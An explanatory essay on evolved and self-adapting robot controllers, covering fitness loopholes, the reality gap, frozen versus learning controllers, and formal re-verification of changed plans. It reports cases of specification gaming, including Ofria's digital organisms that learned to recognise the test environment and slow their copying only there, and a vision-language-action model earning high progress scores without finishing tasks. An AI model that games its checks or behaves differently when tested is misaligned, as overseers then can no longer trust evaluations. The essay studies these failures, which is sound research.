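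Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection, so it can't show how often such cases occur. Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag (2003), in *Evolving Symbolic Controllers*, give a figure for one loophole. They evolved controllers for a simulated Khepera, a small two-wheeled research robot, and scored it for driving fast and straight without hitting anything. Their simulator left out inertia, and with one type of controller, half the runs produced a robot that switched rapidly between full speed forwards and full speed backwards. It scored very well, and it avoided every obstacle because it stayed in place. They closed the loophole by counting only forward movement.

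### Thompson's chip

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, tested every candidate on real hardware instead of in a simulator. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip of small cells that a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits. His experiment used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, where 1,800 bits set what the 100 cells did and how they connected to their neighbours.

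The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock or external components to time the tones with. A signal passed through a cell in only a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeated every 1 or 0.1 milliseconds. Thompson reports that many people thought the task was impossible.

He began with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each string onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was:

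fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of the readings for 1 kHz) − k₂ × (sum of the readings for 10 kHz) |

The score is therefore high when the average output voltage differs greatly between the two tones. Thompson adjusted the constants k₁ and k₂, which are almost equal, so that a circuit that passed its input straight to its output would score zero. When he set both to 1, small measurement effects gave these useless circuits a score above zero, and the search got stuck on them.

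The best of the first 50 circuits put out 5 volts whatever it received. By generation 1,100, the best circuit's output stayed almost perfectly at 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone but not the 10 kHz tone. By generation 2,800 the outputs had swapped, with a low voltage for 1 kHz and a high one for 10 kHz. The formula counts only the size of the difference, so the swap did not affect the score. Anyone who had learned to read the output at generation 1,100 would have mistaken one tone for the other at generation 2,800. The last visible errors disappeared at around generation 4,100, and Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as his final one. The experiment lasted two to three weeks, mostly because each test took five seconds.

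Thompson held cells' outputs constant to see whether the circuit's performance dropped. Doing this to 68 of the 100 cells had no effect, but the circuit needed the other 32. Some of those 32 had no connected path to the output, so according to the wiring diagram they could not have affected it. One had an output that no neighbouring cell used, yet holding that output constant severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that such cells might influence their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

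Human designers usually divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts can affect one another, because otherwise they couldn't predict what the whole circuit would do. Thompson's search had no such restrictions, and a complete wiring diagram was not enough to explain the circuit it produced.

The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly across the range the chip had experienced during the experiment, about 26°C to 36°C. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output for one of the tones pulsed to the wrong voltage for a small part of the time.

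Lehman and colleagues say that the circuit exploited manufacturing peculiarities of its chip. Thompson expected something similar, but in the 1996 paper he tested this only by moving the final population to another region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score. Another circuit in the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score in the new position, and after 100 more generations the search had produced a perfect circuit there. The original circuit was less fragile than its reputation suggests, but it relied on conditions that nobody had written into the task.

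As a remedy, Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, each at a different temperature, and varying the supply voltage as well. A circuit that relied on one chip's peculiarities would then score badly on the others.

### From simulation to a real robot

Because hardware tests are slow, researchers have mostly evolved robot controllers in simulation, which leads to a gap between simulated and real behaviour known as the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey of robot learning, traces this gap to differences in dynamics, perception and sensing, actuation and control, and system design. Evolution adds to the problem by favouring controllers that score well because of the simulator's errors.

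In the mid-1990s Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested whether random noise in the simulation would help. They built a simulation from measurements of a real Khepera robot's sensors and motors, then evolved neural networks in it for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving to a lamp. They did five runs of each task at each of three noise levels: none, the amount measured on the robot, and twice that amount. They then loaded the evolved networks onto the real robot and marked each one out of ten for how closely its behaviour there matched its behaviour in simulation, and separately out of ten for how good and robust its behaviour was in simulation.

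| Task | Average mark for | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | Match between simulation and robot | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Quality of behaviour in simulation | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Driving to a lamp | Match between simulation and robot | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Driving to a lamp | Quality of behaviour in simulation | 6.4 | 6.8 | 5.8 |

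Too little noise and too much noise caused different failures. In one of the runs without noise, the simulated robot learned to circle the arena indefinitely by always turning exactly 90 degrees. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it strayed from the route, and because its network did not respond to anything on one side, it eventually hit things.

Adding as much noise as possible to a simulation doesn't guarantee that the evolved controller will work on a real robot. One of the lamp-seekers that evolved with double noise did very well in simulation but was useless on the real robot. It used one light sensor on each side, and when it faced the lamp directly, both readings were too weak to drive the wheels. In simulation, the extra noise occasionally raised the readings enough to move the robot forward. The real robot jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very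 slowly and sometimes backed into the wall behind it.

Jakobi and colleagues assigned the scores themselves and averaged only five runs for each figure, so the differences in the table are suggestive at best. They also point out that the Khepera is easier to simulate than most robots, and that their method would quickly become less feasible as a robot's interactions with its environment became more complex.

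In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) instead have the search estimate where the simulator can be trusted. The real robot tries a few candidates, and the algorithm compares how each one did on the robot with how it did in simulation. From these comparisons it learns a transferability function, which predicts from a description of a candidate's behaviour how well the simulation will match reality. The search then looks for candidates with both a high fitness score and high predicted transferability. Suppose one gait covers 2 metres in simulation and another covers 1.5 metres, but on the real robot, gaits like the first have fallen far short of their simulated distances and gaits like the second have come close. The search would then have reason to prefer the second gait.

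Cully and Mouret (2014), in *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot*, used this approach on a six-legged robot. After only a few dozen short trials on the robot itself, their algorithm learned a collection of controllers that could take it to every point within its reach. But a controller that transfers well can still be unsafe. A gait that kicks whatever is behind the robot may transfer perfectly, and the transferability function would score it as highly as possible.

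Simulators have improved greatly since then, and according to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* they can now run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, but recent work on evolved robots still finds a gap. *Behavioral Persistence and Incomplete Functional Transfer of Co-evolved Communication in Evolutionary Robotics* (2026) describes two agents that evolved a signal and a response together and were then moved to a different physical environment. As the title indicates, the behaviour persisted but served only part of its former function. A tester who checked only that the robots were still signalling would miss such a failure.

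*Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation* (2026) warns that controllers can exploit regularities in a simulator, even one that represents the task reasonably well. It adds that an evolved signal may not serve the purpose people would naturally assume. Both papers study simple signalling and say little about how large the gap is for other kinds of evolved robot.

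### Engineering with and without surprise

An error-free simulation would close the reality gap, but its users might still not understand why an evolved controller works. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, argue that people who use evolutionary methods have to accept this. They compare two imaginary jobs for the same engineer.

In the first job, a cart delivers mail in an office building by following lines painted on the floor. The client wants the cart to visit every area, never get stuck and leave people room to pass. The engineer designs the layout of the lines rather than the behaviour itself, and can use geometry to work out from the layout what the cart will do. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprise", and say that classical engineering always aims for it.

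In the second job, the client wants a robot that picks up litter at night, and the engineer evolves one. In tests it clears 72 per cent of the items on the floor. The client is delighted, but the engineer can't fully explain the result in terms of sensors, motors and control program. If the client moves to another building or wants a different disposal policy, the engineer can only evolve the robot again. Ronald and Sipper call such work "emergent engineering" and say it involves "unsurprising surprise", because the engineer expects the robot to work and knows roughly how well, but can't say why.

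Under their definition, behaviour is surprising when an observer knows every connection in the controller and still can't see how those connections lead to the behaviour. Neural networks that learn to recognise handwriting also meet this definition, so it doesn't apply only to evolved controllers. Learned controllers, which most present humanoids use, would probably meet it too, as the litter robot does.

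Ronald and Sipper think surprise is unavoidable if people want machines to do things that people can't specify exactly. They say the only acceptable way to gain confidence in evolved products is "an extremely rigorous testing regime". Engineers trust a classical design because they have a theory of the conditions under which it will work. They have no such theory for an evolved design, so all their confidence has to come from tests. Ronald and Sipper mention anti-lock brakes as a product that could benefit from the most advanced control methods but carries high legal risks if it behaves unexpectedly.

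The litter robot also shows how little a single test result may reveal. The client can learn from the 72 per cent figure how much litter the robot clears, but not whether it also picks up dropped keys or what it does when it reaches a cleaner's foot.

### The search may be unpredictable, but the product can stay fixed

Ronald and Sipper distinguish surprises that affect only the engineer from those that reach the customer. If an evolutionary algorithm works out how to pack goods onto a pallet, the time it needs may vary wildly from run to run, but anyone can check whether the finished packing fits. A defender of evolved designs can likewise argue that a robot's maker may use an unpredictable search, as long as it then chooses one result, freezes it and tests it before release.

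In a well-known example from hardware design, an evolutionary algorithm produced a small, odd-looking antenna of bent wire for the satellites of NASA's Space Technology 5 mission. Engineers built it, tested it on the ground and launched it in 2006. Its design didn't change in flight, so the ground tests remained valid regardless of how the algorithm had found the shape.

An antenna is much easier to test than a controller. Engineers mainly need to know how strongly it transmits and receives in each direction at the frequencies the mission uses, and they can measure most of that. The Khepera robot has eight distance sensors. If each could give only ten readings, there would be 100 million combinations, and a tester who tried one every second would need more than three years. Some controllers also have memory, so the same readings can lead to different actions depending on what came before.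 Tests can cover only a tiny part of what a robot with cameras may encounter.

Freezing prevents later change in any controller, and in an evolved one it also stops loopholes in the fitness function from shaping the design further. But it doesn't remove what the search has already built in. When Thompson opened his laboratory windows, the circuit's output changed even though all 1,800 bits of its configuration stayed the same. A frozen controller that evolved in one building may similarly depend on the colour of the floor or the grip of the carpet, and its maker may learn of this only when someone uses the robot elsewhere. Pinville, Koos and colleagues point out in *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics* that researchers assess evolved controllers in only one or a few environments, so good performance in new ones isn't guaranteed. They add that much of the work on robustness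 deals only with conditions close to those used in the assessment.

Makers also need to keep the final tests separate from the search. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate, from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. These organisms passed the test and then copied quickly in their normal environment.

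Ofria drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some of them passed the test by chance. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent while the organisms were running and removing any that would have copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

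These organisms were not robots, and they evolved to pass the test because their survival depended on it. A robot maker could accidentally cause something similar by repeatedly evolving and testing controllers until one passes, because the test then in effect becomes part of the fitness function. A controller may pass because it suits that particular test. To avoid this, the maker can freeze the controller first and then test it in conditions that weren't used to select it. If the controller fails and the maker resumes the search, the next controller needs new tests.

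### Evolved controllers that people can read

Freezing also doesn't make an opaque controller easier to understand, so some researchers have restricted the search to controllers that people can read. Godzik and colleagues compared an ordinary evolved network, which turns sensor readings directly into motor speeds, to a program in machine language. They proposed a symbolic controller, which is still a neural network but chooses among named actions. Four of its eight outputs stand for forward, right, left and backward, and the robot takes the action with the highest output. The other four set a detail of each action, such as how fast to drive or how far to turn.

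In the obstacle task, this restriction didn't reduce performance once the loophole was closed. Over ten runs with networks of similar size, the symbolic controllers scored 1,197 on average and the ordinary ones 1,132. The symbolic controllers' scores also varied less from run to run, with a standard deviation of 16, compared with 55 for the ordinary ones.

In a harder task, the robot had to keep moving around an arena while its battery ran down, find a charging area marked by a light, and stay there long enough to recharge. Ordinary controllers averaged 6,044, and symbolic controllers that chose among simple movements averaged 5,902. A symbolic supervisor scored highest, averaging 6,442. This network chose at each moment among four previously evolved behaviours: avoiding obstacles, following light, sweeping an area and stopping.

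Behaviour trees are another readable form of controller. A behaviour tree is a branching set of conditions and actions that the robot works through in a fixed order, for example "if the battery is low, go to the charger; otherwise, sweep the floor". An evolutionary algorithm can add, remove and rearrange the branches. An engineer can then read the tree, delete a branch that does nothing useful or place a safety rule above all the others. A small tree may also be easier to prove things about than a neural network. But a tree with hundreds of branches can be as hard to follow as any long program, and even a short one is unclear if its actions are poorly named.

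Godzik and colleagues found that the name of an evolved behaviour can be misleading. They counted how often a supervisor used each of its four behaviours, and it almost never used light following, even though the robot had to reach a light to recharge. When the robot saw the light, the supervisor selected "stop" and then obstacle avoidance. The fitness function for "stop" rewarded a low speed at the robot's centre, and every version that evolved achieved this by turning the two wheels in opposite directions, so that the robot spun rapidly on the spot. The supervisor was using "stop" to turn towards the light. Named behaviours made this much easier to discover than a list of motor speeds would have, but anyone who relied on the name "stop" would have expected the robot to stand still.

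## What does a robot lose by staying fixed?

A maker can test a controller thoroughly and freeze it before release. Ten years later the controller will be the same, but the conditions it was tested under will have changed. Nguyen and colleagues list four things that keep changing after a humanoid's release: the world around it, its own body, the knowledge it needs and the skills people expect of it.

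A robot's surroundings change when a family buys a dishwasher whose racks slide out at a different height. Its body changes when a knee motor wears down or a technician replaces a hand. Its knowledge goes out of date when a drug company redesigns a box, and it may then bring the wrong medicine. The skills it needs change when an owner who only wanted help carrying the shopping breaks a hip and needs help getting out of a chair.

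Of these changes, those to the robot's body are the hardest for a fixed controller to handle. The new medicine box looks the same everywhere, so the maker can retrain the controller once and send every robot the same reviewed update. But only one robot has the worn knee, nobody at the company knows about it, and the robot may have no direct sign of it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that wear, sensor drift or a new load may first appear only as worse performance.

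### Recovering from a broken leg

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a six-legged robot that can find a new gait after damage. Most of the work is done before release, in a simulation of the undamaged robot. The robot has 18 motors, and 36 numbers define a gait by setting the size and timing of each joint's swings. An evolutionary search varies these numbers and sorts the resulting gaits by how much of the time each foot is on the ground (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent). With six feet, that makes 5⁶ = 15,625 possible types of gait.

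This evolutionary algorithm keeps the fastest gait it finds of each type, whereas an ordinary one would keep only the fastest gaits overall. The fastest gait that barely uses the middle left leg may be slow on an intact robot but becomes valuable when that leg breaks. After 40 million simulated tests, which took about two weeks on one computer, the search produced a map of about 13,000 gaits, each with its simulated speed.

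When the robot later senses that it has slowed down, it tries the most promising gait in the map and measures its speed with an onboard depth camera. It then revises its estimates for the other gaits. After a single trial, and leaving out measurement noise, the rule is:

new estimate for a gait = its simulated speed + k × (measured speed of the tested gait − simulated speed of the tested gait)

The number k is 1 for the tested gait and falls towards 0 for gaits that use the legs very differently. Suppose that gait A ran at 0.32 metres per second in simulation, but the damaged robot manages only 0.10. Gait B uses the legs in much the same way (k = 0.8), so its estimate drops from 0.30 to about 0.12. Gait C hardly uses the broken leg (k = 0.1), so its estimate drops only from 0.27 to about 0.25, and the robot tries it next. The robot needs few trials because one bad result lowers the estimates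 for all similar gaits. It also gives some preference to gaits whose estimates are still uncertain, and it stops when a measured speed exceeds 90 per cent of the best remaining estimate.

Cully and colleagues tested this on the physical robot in six conditions, with 40 runs of each, and compared the results with a widely used hand-designed gait.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Median after adaptation (m/s) |
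|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the median recovery took 66 seconds and eight trials. Nine runs in ten took between 24 and 134 seconds. The method also worked on a physical eight-jointed robot arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. Across 14 kinds of damage, the arm usually found a way to do this within 30 seconds. The map was essential, since in simulation a standard search over the 36 numbers found no working controllers without it.

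The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline because it is meant for a robot with six working legs. A manufacturer could instead install a backup gait for each leg that might break. Cully and colleagues, whose robot does not diagnose its damage, reply that this approach requires engineers to foresee every kind of damage and the robot to diagnose it correctly, and that such systems often fail at one or the other.

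The robot also changes less than it seems to. All 13,000 gaits exist before release, and the robot only chooses among them by a fixed rule, so it is close to an adaptive controller. A maker could check every gait in simulation and delete any that kicks. But the maker couldn't check every gait on every possible damaged body, and the robot measures its trials by speed alone.

Later methods interrupt the robot's work less. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a successor called Reset-free Trial and Error, which also starts from a precomputed map. The damaged robot learns how its movements differ from the predicted ones and plans its next actions accordingly, so it can continue its task while learning. Nguyen and colleagues describe a legged robot with 12 joints that learned a model of its own body from a single onboard camera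 and could detect damage by comparing the model's predictions with what the camera showed. They add that most such systems handle one kind of change at a time, whereas a robot in service may face a new load, room and user at once.

### What robots have gained by learning in use

Much recent work on learning in use concerns vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *EVOLVE-VLA* (Bai, Gao and Shou, 2025) lets one practise in simulation without anyone telling it whether it has succeeded. The simulated robot attempts a task several times with some random variation. A second network compares camera images from different moments to estimate how much of the task is done, and training then makes the movements from the better attempts more likely. Single estimates are noisy, so the system combines them step by step. Each new estimate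 closes that percentage of the remaining gap to completion, so two estimates of 50 per cent bring the total to 50 and then to 75.

Bai and colleagues took a model trained on one set of tasks and moved it to ten others for which it had seen no demonstrations. It succeeded in 0 per cent of attempts before practice and 20.8 per cent after. Ordinary training with a single human demonstration of each new task gives 40.1 per cent, about twice as high. The practising model also found a loophole of the kind familiar from evolved controllers, sometimes bringing the scene close enough to the goal to earn a high progress estimate without finishing the task. Bai and colleagues leave physical robots to future work, partly because uncontrolled behaviour early in training could damage the robot or its surroundings.

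*SEES* (2026) uses the same family of simulated tasks, called LIBERO, but trains the robot on tasks it often fails. It adds at most three of these tasks in each round and accepts the new version only if it passes a validation test. The robot also succeeded more often on related tasks outside this training.

*π∗0.6* (2025) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that learned from its own experience on physical robots. Training on this experience more than doubled the number of jobs it completed successfully per hour when folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the same progress-estimating network as Bai and colleagues on four physical tasks. When people helped the robots explore, the success rate reached 100 per cent on all four, though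 each task was tested only ten times.

In the largest hardware trial, reported in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots pooled their experience to improve one shared policy. When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the end of the attempt and searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. It then gives extra weight to what the successful robots did next. People label each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene, but don't demonstrate corrections at this stage. The final tests used two robots that had contributed no training data, with 120 attempts per task. Success rates on the five tasks ranged from 93.3 to 99.2 per cent.

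| Work | Setting | Task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Simulation | 40 LIBERO tasks, full set of demonstrations | 89.2% | 95.8% |
| Bai and colleagues | Simulation | The same tasks, one demonstration each | 43.6% | 61.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Simulation | 10 LIBERO tasks, no demonstrations | 0% | 20.8% |
| *SEES* | Simulation | Four sets of LIBERO tasks | 53.1% | 65.4% |
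| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Hardware | Packaging phones | 79.2% | 98.3% |

A maker that ignored its robots' experience would give up these large gains. But the figures measure only task completion, not force or distance from people, and most of the gains don't require each robot to change by itself. Once the fleet's shared policy packages phones successfully 98.3 per cent of the time, its maker could freeze it, test it for safety and install it on every robot. The fleet result therefore supports retraining on real experience, which the fixed-design principle allows.

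### A fixed controller in a worn body

Damage and wear also turn the safety argument for freezing a controller into an argument against it, because the maker tested the controller and body together, and freezing preserves only the controller.

Suppose a delivery robot moves at 1 metre per second and starts braking when a person is 0.3 metres away. With new brakes, it decelerates at 2 metres per second squared and stops in 0.25 metres. After two years the brakes are half as strong, so the robot needs 0.5 metres to stop and hits the person at about 0.6 metres per second, even though its controller sends the same commands as it did in the test. The hours it ran safely with good brakes are of little use in predicting this collision. A controller that measured its own braking and allowed more room would have stopped the robot before it reached the person.

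A defender of fixed design can answer that a worn robot should stop and wait for a mechanic. The maker can schedule inspections, have the robot test its brakes every morning, and install a monitor that compares its movements with their normal pattern without changing the controller. Nguyen and colleagues describe such a monitor, called RAPT. With its threshold set to give a false alarm in 0.5 per cent of runs, RAPT improved detection of unfamiliar conditions over the best alternative by 37 per cent in simulation and 12.5 per cent on hardware.

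Adaptation can also hide a fault. A robot that compensates well for a failing hip joint keeps walking normally, so its owner has no reason to call anyone until the joint breaks on the stairs. A robot that adapts to damage therefore still needs to report it. But stopping and waiting for a mechanic, as defenders of fixed design suggest, works only where stopping is safe and a mechanic can come. Otherwise, a damaged robot with a fixed controller will behave in ways nobody tested, just as it would if it were learning.

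### Frozen weights with a short memory

A network with fixed weights (the connection strengths it learned in training) can still respond to a changed body if its inputs include a short record of the robot's recent commands and movements. If the robot's arms rise more slowly than usual after the same command, it is probably holding something heavy. Before release, the network can learn to recognise this pattern and push harder.

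SplitAdapter, a humanoid system in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, takes this approach. Its engineers froze a policy for walking and carrying, then added two small networks that take the robot's recent history as input. One estimates the object's mass, and the other estimates how the robot's own movements differ from those expected under the policy. With a 6 kg load, outside the training range, the robot completed the whole task 93.3 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for an adapter that combined both estimates. Nguyen and colleagues don't say whether these figures come from simulation or hardware.

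Because its memory is so short, such a robot doesn't drift from the version its maker tested, but it can adjust only to the kinds of change its training prepared it for. A robot that practised with many loads but always with two good knees may do badly with only one. It learns no new skills, and it has to rediscover a stiff knee every time it starts up. It may also misread what it feels, so if someone leans on its arm, it could take the person for a heavy box and push back.

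Sometimes a person can tell the robot what has changed. GentleHumanoid, another system in the survey, uses a single policy that takes a force limit between 5 and 15 newtons as an input. Five newtons is gentle enough to hold a balloon, and 15 is enough to help someone stand up. On a physical Unitree G1 humanoid, the arm gave way at about 10 newtons, compared with 24.6 and 51.1 newtons for two controllers that tracked their movements rigidly. The setting can be changed for the owner with the broken hip without retraining the policy.

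A longer memory lets a robot do more but makes it somewhat less predictable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, tested a robot in which a language model writes short programs that use either a frozen movement policy or scripted movements. After each attempt, the language model records what worked. In ten simulated tasks, this system succeeded in 64.8 per cent of test attempts, compared with an average of 28 per cent for the movement policy alone. The scripted movements probably account for much of that difference. The notes let the robot work around the policy's weaknesses but can't repair them. Because the notes are kept, such a robot learns in use even though its weights are frozen.

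### Retraining followed by a tested version

Zhang and colleagues built a second system, ROBO-COP, which adds retraining to the language model's notes. It follows much the same practice as software companies, which number their releases, test each one before it replaces the last, and keep the old one in case they need to go back. ROBO-COP cuts recordings of the robot's work into separate skills and keeps the successful ones, even from attempts that failed overall. If the robot picked up a cup properly and then dropped it, the pick-up still becomes training data. Once it has enough useful examples, the system pauses work and trains a candidate policy.

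The candidate then goes on probation. The robot tries it first on the skills it is meant to improve, and falls back on the old policy or a scripted movement if it fails. The system adopts the candidate only if three conditions hold:

- overall success during the trial period is no worse than the old version's recent success, within a set margin;
- skills that earlier updates added haven't become worse by more than a set margin, where there is enough data to tell;
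- a language model that reviews the records finds that the target skills actually work.

Otherwise the old policy stays. The system then marks as unverified any notes that advise against using the policy, because they may describe a version that is no longer running.

In simulation, ROBO-COP succeeded in 73.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 64.8 per cent for the system with a frozen policy. ROBO-COP decides when to retrain and whether to accept each new policy, and it rejected 5 of 12. A third version, which retrained every 30 attempts and installed each result without a test, reached only 65.8 per cent, so almost all of the benefit depended on those decisions. On the three tasks that the original policy could already do alone, ROBO-COP did worse than the frozen system, with 80.0 per cent against 89.3.

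In hardware tests, the average success rate over three tasks rose from 38.3 to 50.0 per cent, but the whole gain came from one task. In that task, the robot moved a pot's lid to a towel and its contents to a plate, and its successes rose from 7 in 20 attempts to 14. On another task the system rejected its candidate update, and on the third it skipped training. When Zhang and colleagues forced an update on the third task and installed it untested, successes fell from 8 in 20 attempts to 4. The samples are small, but like the simulation results, they suggest that a robot's latest version may well be worse than its previous one.

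ROBO-COP's trials test for success rather than safety. On hardware the trial period lasts ten attempts. Even if none of them injured anyone, the chance of an injury per attempt could be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The robot also runs its trials on real jobs, and no person has to approve the result. A maker that followed the fixed-design principle would move the trials to a laboratory, run far more of them, measure forces and distances as well as success, and have engineers sign off the release. The fleet approach fits this well because its training is already central. But its robots may run different versions while learning continues, so the maker would have to record which version each one had.

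Such caution takes time, and a two-week review doesn't help a robot that has just lost the use of a leg. A shared update suits faults that many robots have in common but does little for one robot's bent wrist. The maker also needs recordings from the places where its robots work, which some households won't want to provide.

### On another planet and in a home

A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, depending on where the planets are. A rover that signals for help therefore waits at least 6 minutes for an engineer's reply, and Cully and colleagues' robot would usually have recovered by then. Nobody can visit to replace a leg, and a lone rover has no fleet to learn from. There are no bystanders, so a few clumsy trial gaits endanger only the rover, although losing it may end the mission.

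Even there, changes that people have reviewed can keep a damaged robot working. When one of the six wheels on NASA's Spirit rover stopped turning in 2006, engineers on Earth had it drive backwards and drag the wheel, and it went on exploring for years. A rover on firm ground can stand still for a week while people decide what to do. The case for letting a robot adapt on its own is strongest when waiting is dangerous, as when a walking robot is sliding down a slope or its solar panels are in shade. A map of gaits that engineers checked before launch would suit such emergencies better than open-ended learning.

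In a home, most of these conditions are reversed. A technician can come within days, the maker can send an update overnight, and thousands of similar robots can supply the experience for it. Trying eight gaits in a living room with a toddler is a serious risk, while stopping usually just leaves the floor dirty. So a household robot can keep its weights frozen, adjust to loads through a short memory, receive new skills in tested versions, and switch itself off when its body no longer responds as expected. It is harder when the robot can't safely switch off. If a knee motor fails while it is lifting someone out of the bath, it has to respond within a second or two, and its response will depend on what its maker prepared it for.

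## Can a controller be proved safe again after each change?

Each time a robot changes its controller, it must build up safe running hours again from zero as evidence of safety. A proof doesn't require running hours, so if a computer could check every new version against a list of safety properties within seconds, the robot could alter its own controller and still use only versions that had passed.

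Proving that a controller is safe is called verification, and repeating the proof after a change is called re-verification. This works well for some small controllers, but it is still largely infeasible for the large neural networks in most of today's humanoids.

### Searching every state

Model checking verifies controllers that have a finite number of states. An engineer lists the states, the actions allowed in each one and the state that follows each action, then writes the safety property in a formal language. A program starts from each possible starting state and follows every allowed action to every state the robot can reach. If it finds no violation, it returns "yes". Otherwise it returns a counterexample, the series of steps that led to the violation. The search always ends because there are finitely many states. Unlike an ordinary test, which tries only some of the things a robot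 might do, model checking covers everything the model allows.

Gordon mentions a model checker that found an error in a control system designed to protect buildings in earthquakes. The error would have made the system strengthen vibrations instead of damping them.

Her main example is the planetary mission with two rovers and a lander. Rover F collects samples far away, rover I carries them from F to lander L, and L transmits data to Earth. Each machine's plan is a finite-state automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. One safety property is that rover I must never deliver samples while the lander transmits, because the lander would then take in new data while sending old data.

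A simplified version is small enough to search by hand. Suppose that F always delivers and the lander never pauses. Rover I is then either receiving or delivering, and the lander is either receiving or transmitting. At each step, both machines act, observe what the other did, and move to their next states. Rover I always starts in its receiving state.

| Rover I | Lander | Where the plans lead next | Reachable from the start? |
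|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving | Transmitting | I delivering, lander receiving | Yes |
| Delivering | Receiving | Both receiving | Yes |
| Receiving | Receiving | I receiving, lander transmitting | Yes |
| Delivering | Transmitting | No change | No |

The search visits the three reachable combinations and returns to its starting point. Only the combination in which rover I delivers and the lander transmits would break the property, and no path leads there, so the model checker returns "yes". Gordon says that most readers could not work out the answer for the full plans from the diagrams, even though the plans are very small. Her model checker confirmed that the full plans satisfy this property and a second one, that if F delivers, the lander eventually receives.

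The number of combinations grows quickly as machines are added. Three machines with 45 states each have 91,125 combinations, and ten have about 34 million billion. Researchers have ways to avoid visiting every state separately, and Gordon cites a team that checked a system with 10¹²⁰ states in 1994. But she adds that many of these techniques apply only to certain systems, and few are fully automatic.

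### Which changes can break a property?

A model checker verifies the plans of Gordon's agents before release and again after each mutation in the field. If a check fails, the agent can try a different mutation or use the counterexample to repair the plan. Because an agent may need to act quickly, Gordon wanted to know which mutations are safe to make without another check.

Suppose the lander's transmitter breaks, so the lander removes "transmit" from its allowed actions and can only pause where it used to transmit. Every sequence of actions the new plan permits was already possible under the old plan. The earlier check showed that rover I never delivers during a transmission in any of the old sequences, so it never does in the remaining ones.

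Adding an action, by contrast, can break a property that held before. Suppose a mutation allows the lander to transmit in its receiving state. In the simplified example, the machines start with rover I receiving and the lander transmitting. One step later, rover I is delivering and the lander is in its receiving state, where it may now transmit. The model checker would return this two-step counterexample. Allowing the lander to pause and stay in its receiving state would leave this property intact but break the other one, because the lander could then pause for ever and never receive. The agent therefore has to check each addition against every property.

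Gordon turns this reasoning into theorems. She writes L(S) for the set of all action sequences that plan S permits, and S satisfies a property only if every sequence in L(S) does.

- **Theorem 1.** If plan S is identical to plan S′ except for additional transitions, then L(S′) ⊆ L(S).
- **Theorem 2.** The same holds if S differs from S′ only because one existing transition has a wider condition, so that more actions can trigger it.

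Deleting a transition or narrowing its condition therefore preserves every property that the plan already satisfied, but adding a transition or widening a condition is not guaranteed to preserve properties of any type.

The other two theorems concern invariance and response properties. An invariance property requires that something never happens, as in the rule about delivering and transmitting. A response property requires that every occurrence of a trigger is eventually followed by a certain response, as in the rule that the lander must receive after F delivers.

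- **Theorem 3.** A change is guaranteed to preserve every invariance property if and only if it cannot make any state or action reachable that was not reachable before.
- **Theorem 4.** If a type of change can introduce a new sequence with an endlessly repeating part, it cannot be guaranteed to preserve response properties.

These theorems matter for changes that move a condition from one transition to another. Such changes are common because a plan must specify what happens in every situation, so an agent that deletes a transition often has to replace it. The simplest replacement is to stay in the current state.

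Suppose all three machines follow one shared plan, and an agent changes it so that when rover I is receiving and the lander is transmitting, both stay in those states. The change makes no new combination of states reachable, so rover I still never delivers during a transmission. But the machines can now repeat that step forever, with F delivering and the lander never receiving, which breaks the response property.

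If each machine has its own plan, a similar change can break the invariance property too. In Gordon's example, the lander keeps transmitting when it would previously have switched to receiving. Rover I's plan has not changed, so it moves on to delivering as before. The lander is now transmitting while Rover I is delivering, which the property forbids, although the lander changed only its own plan and added no new action.

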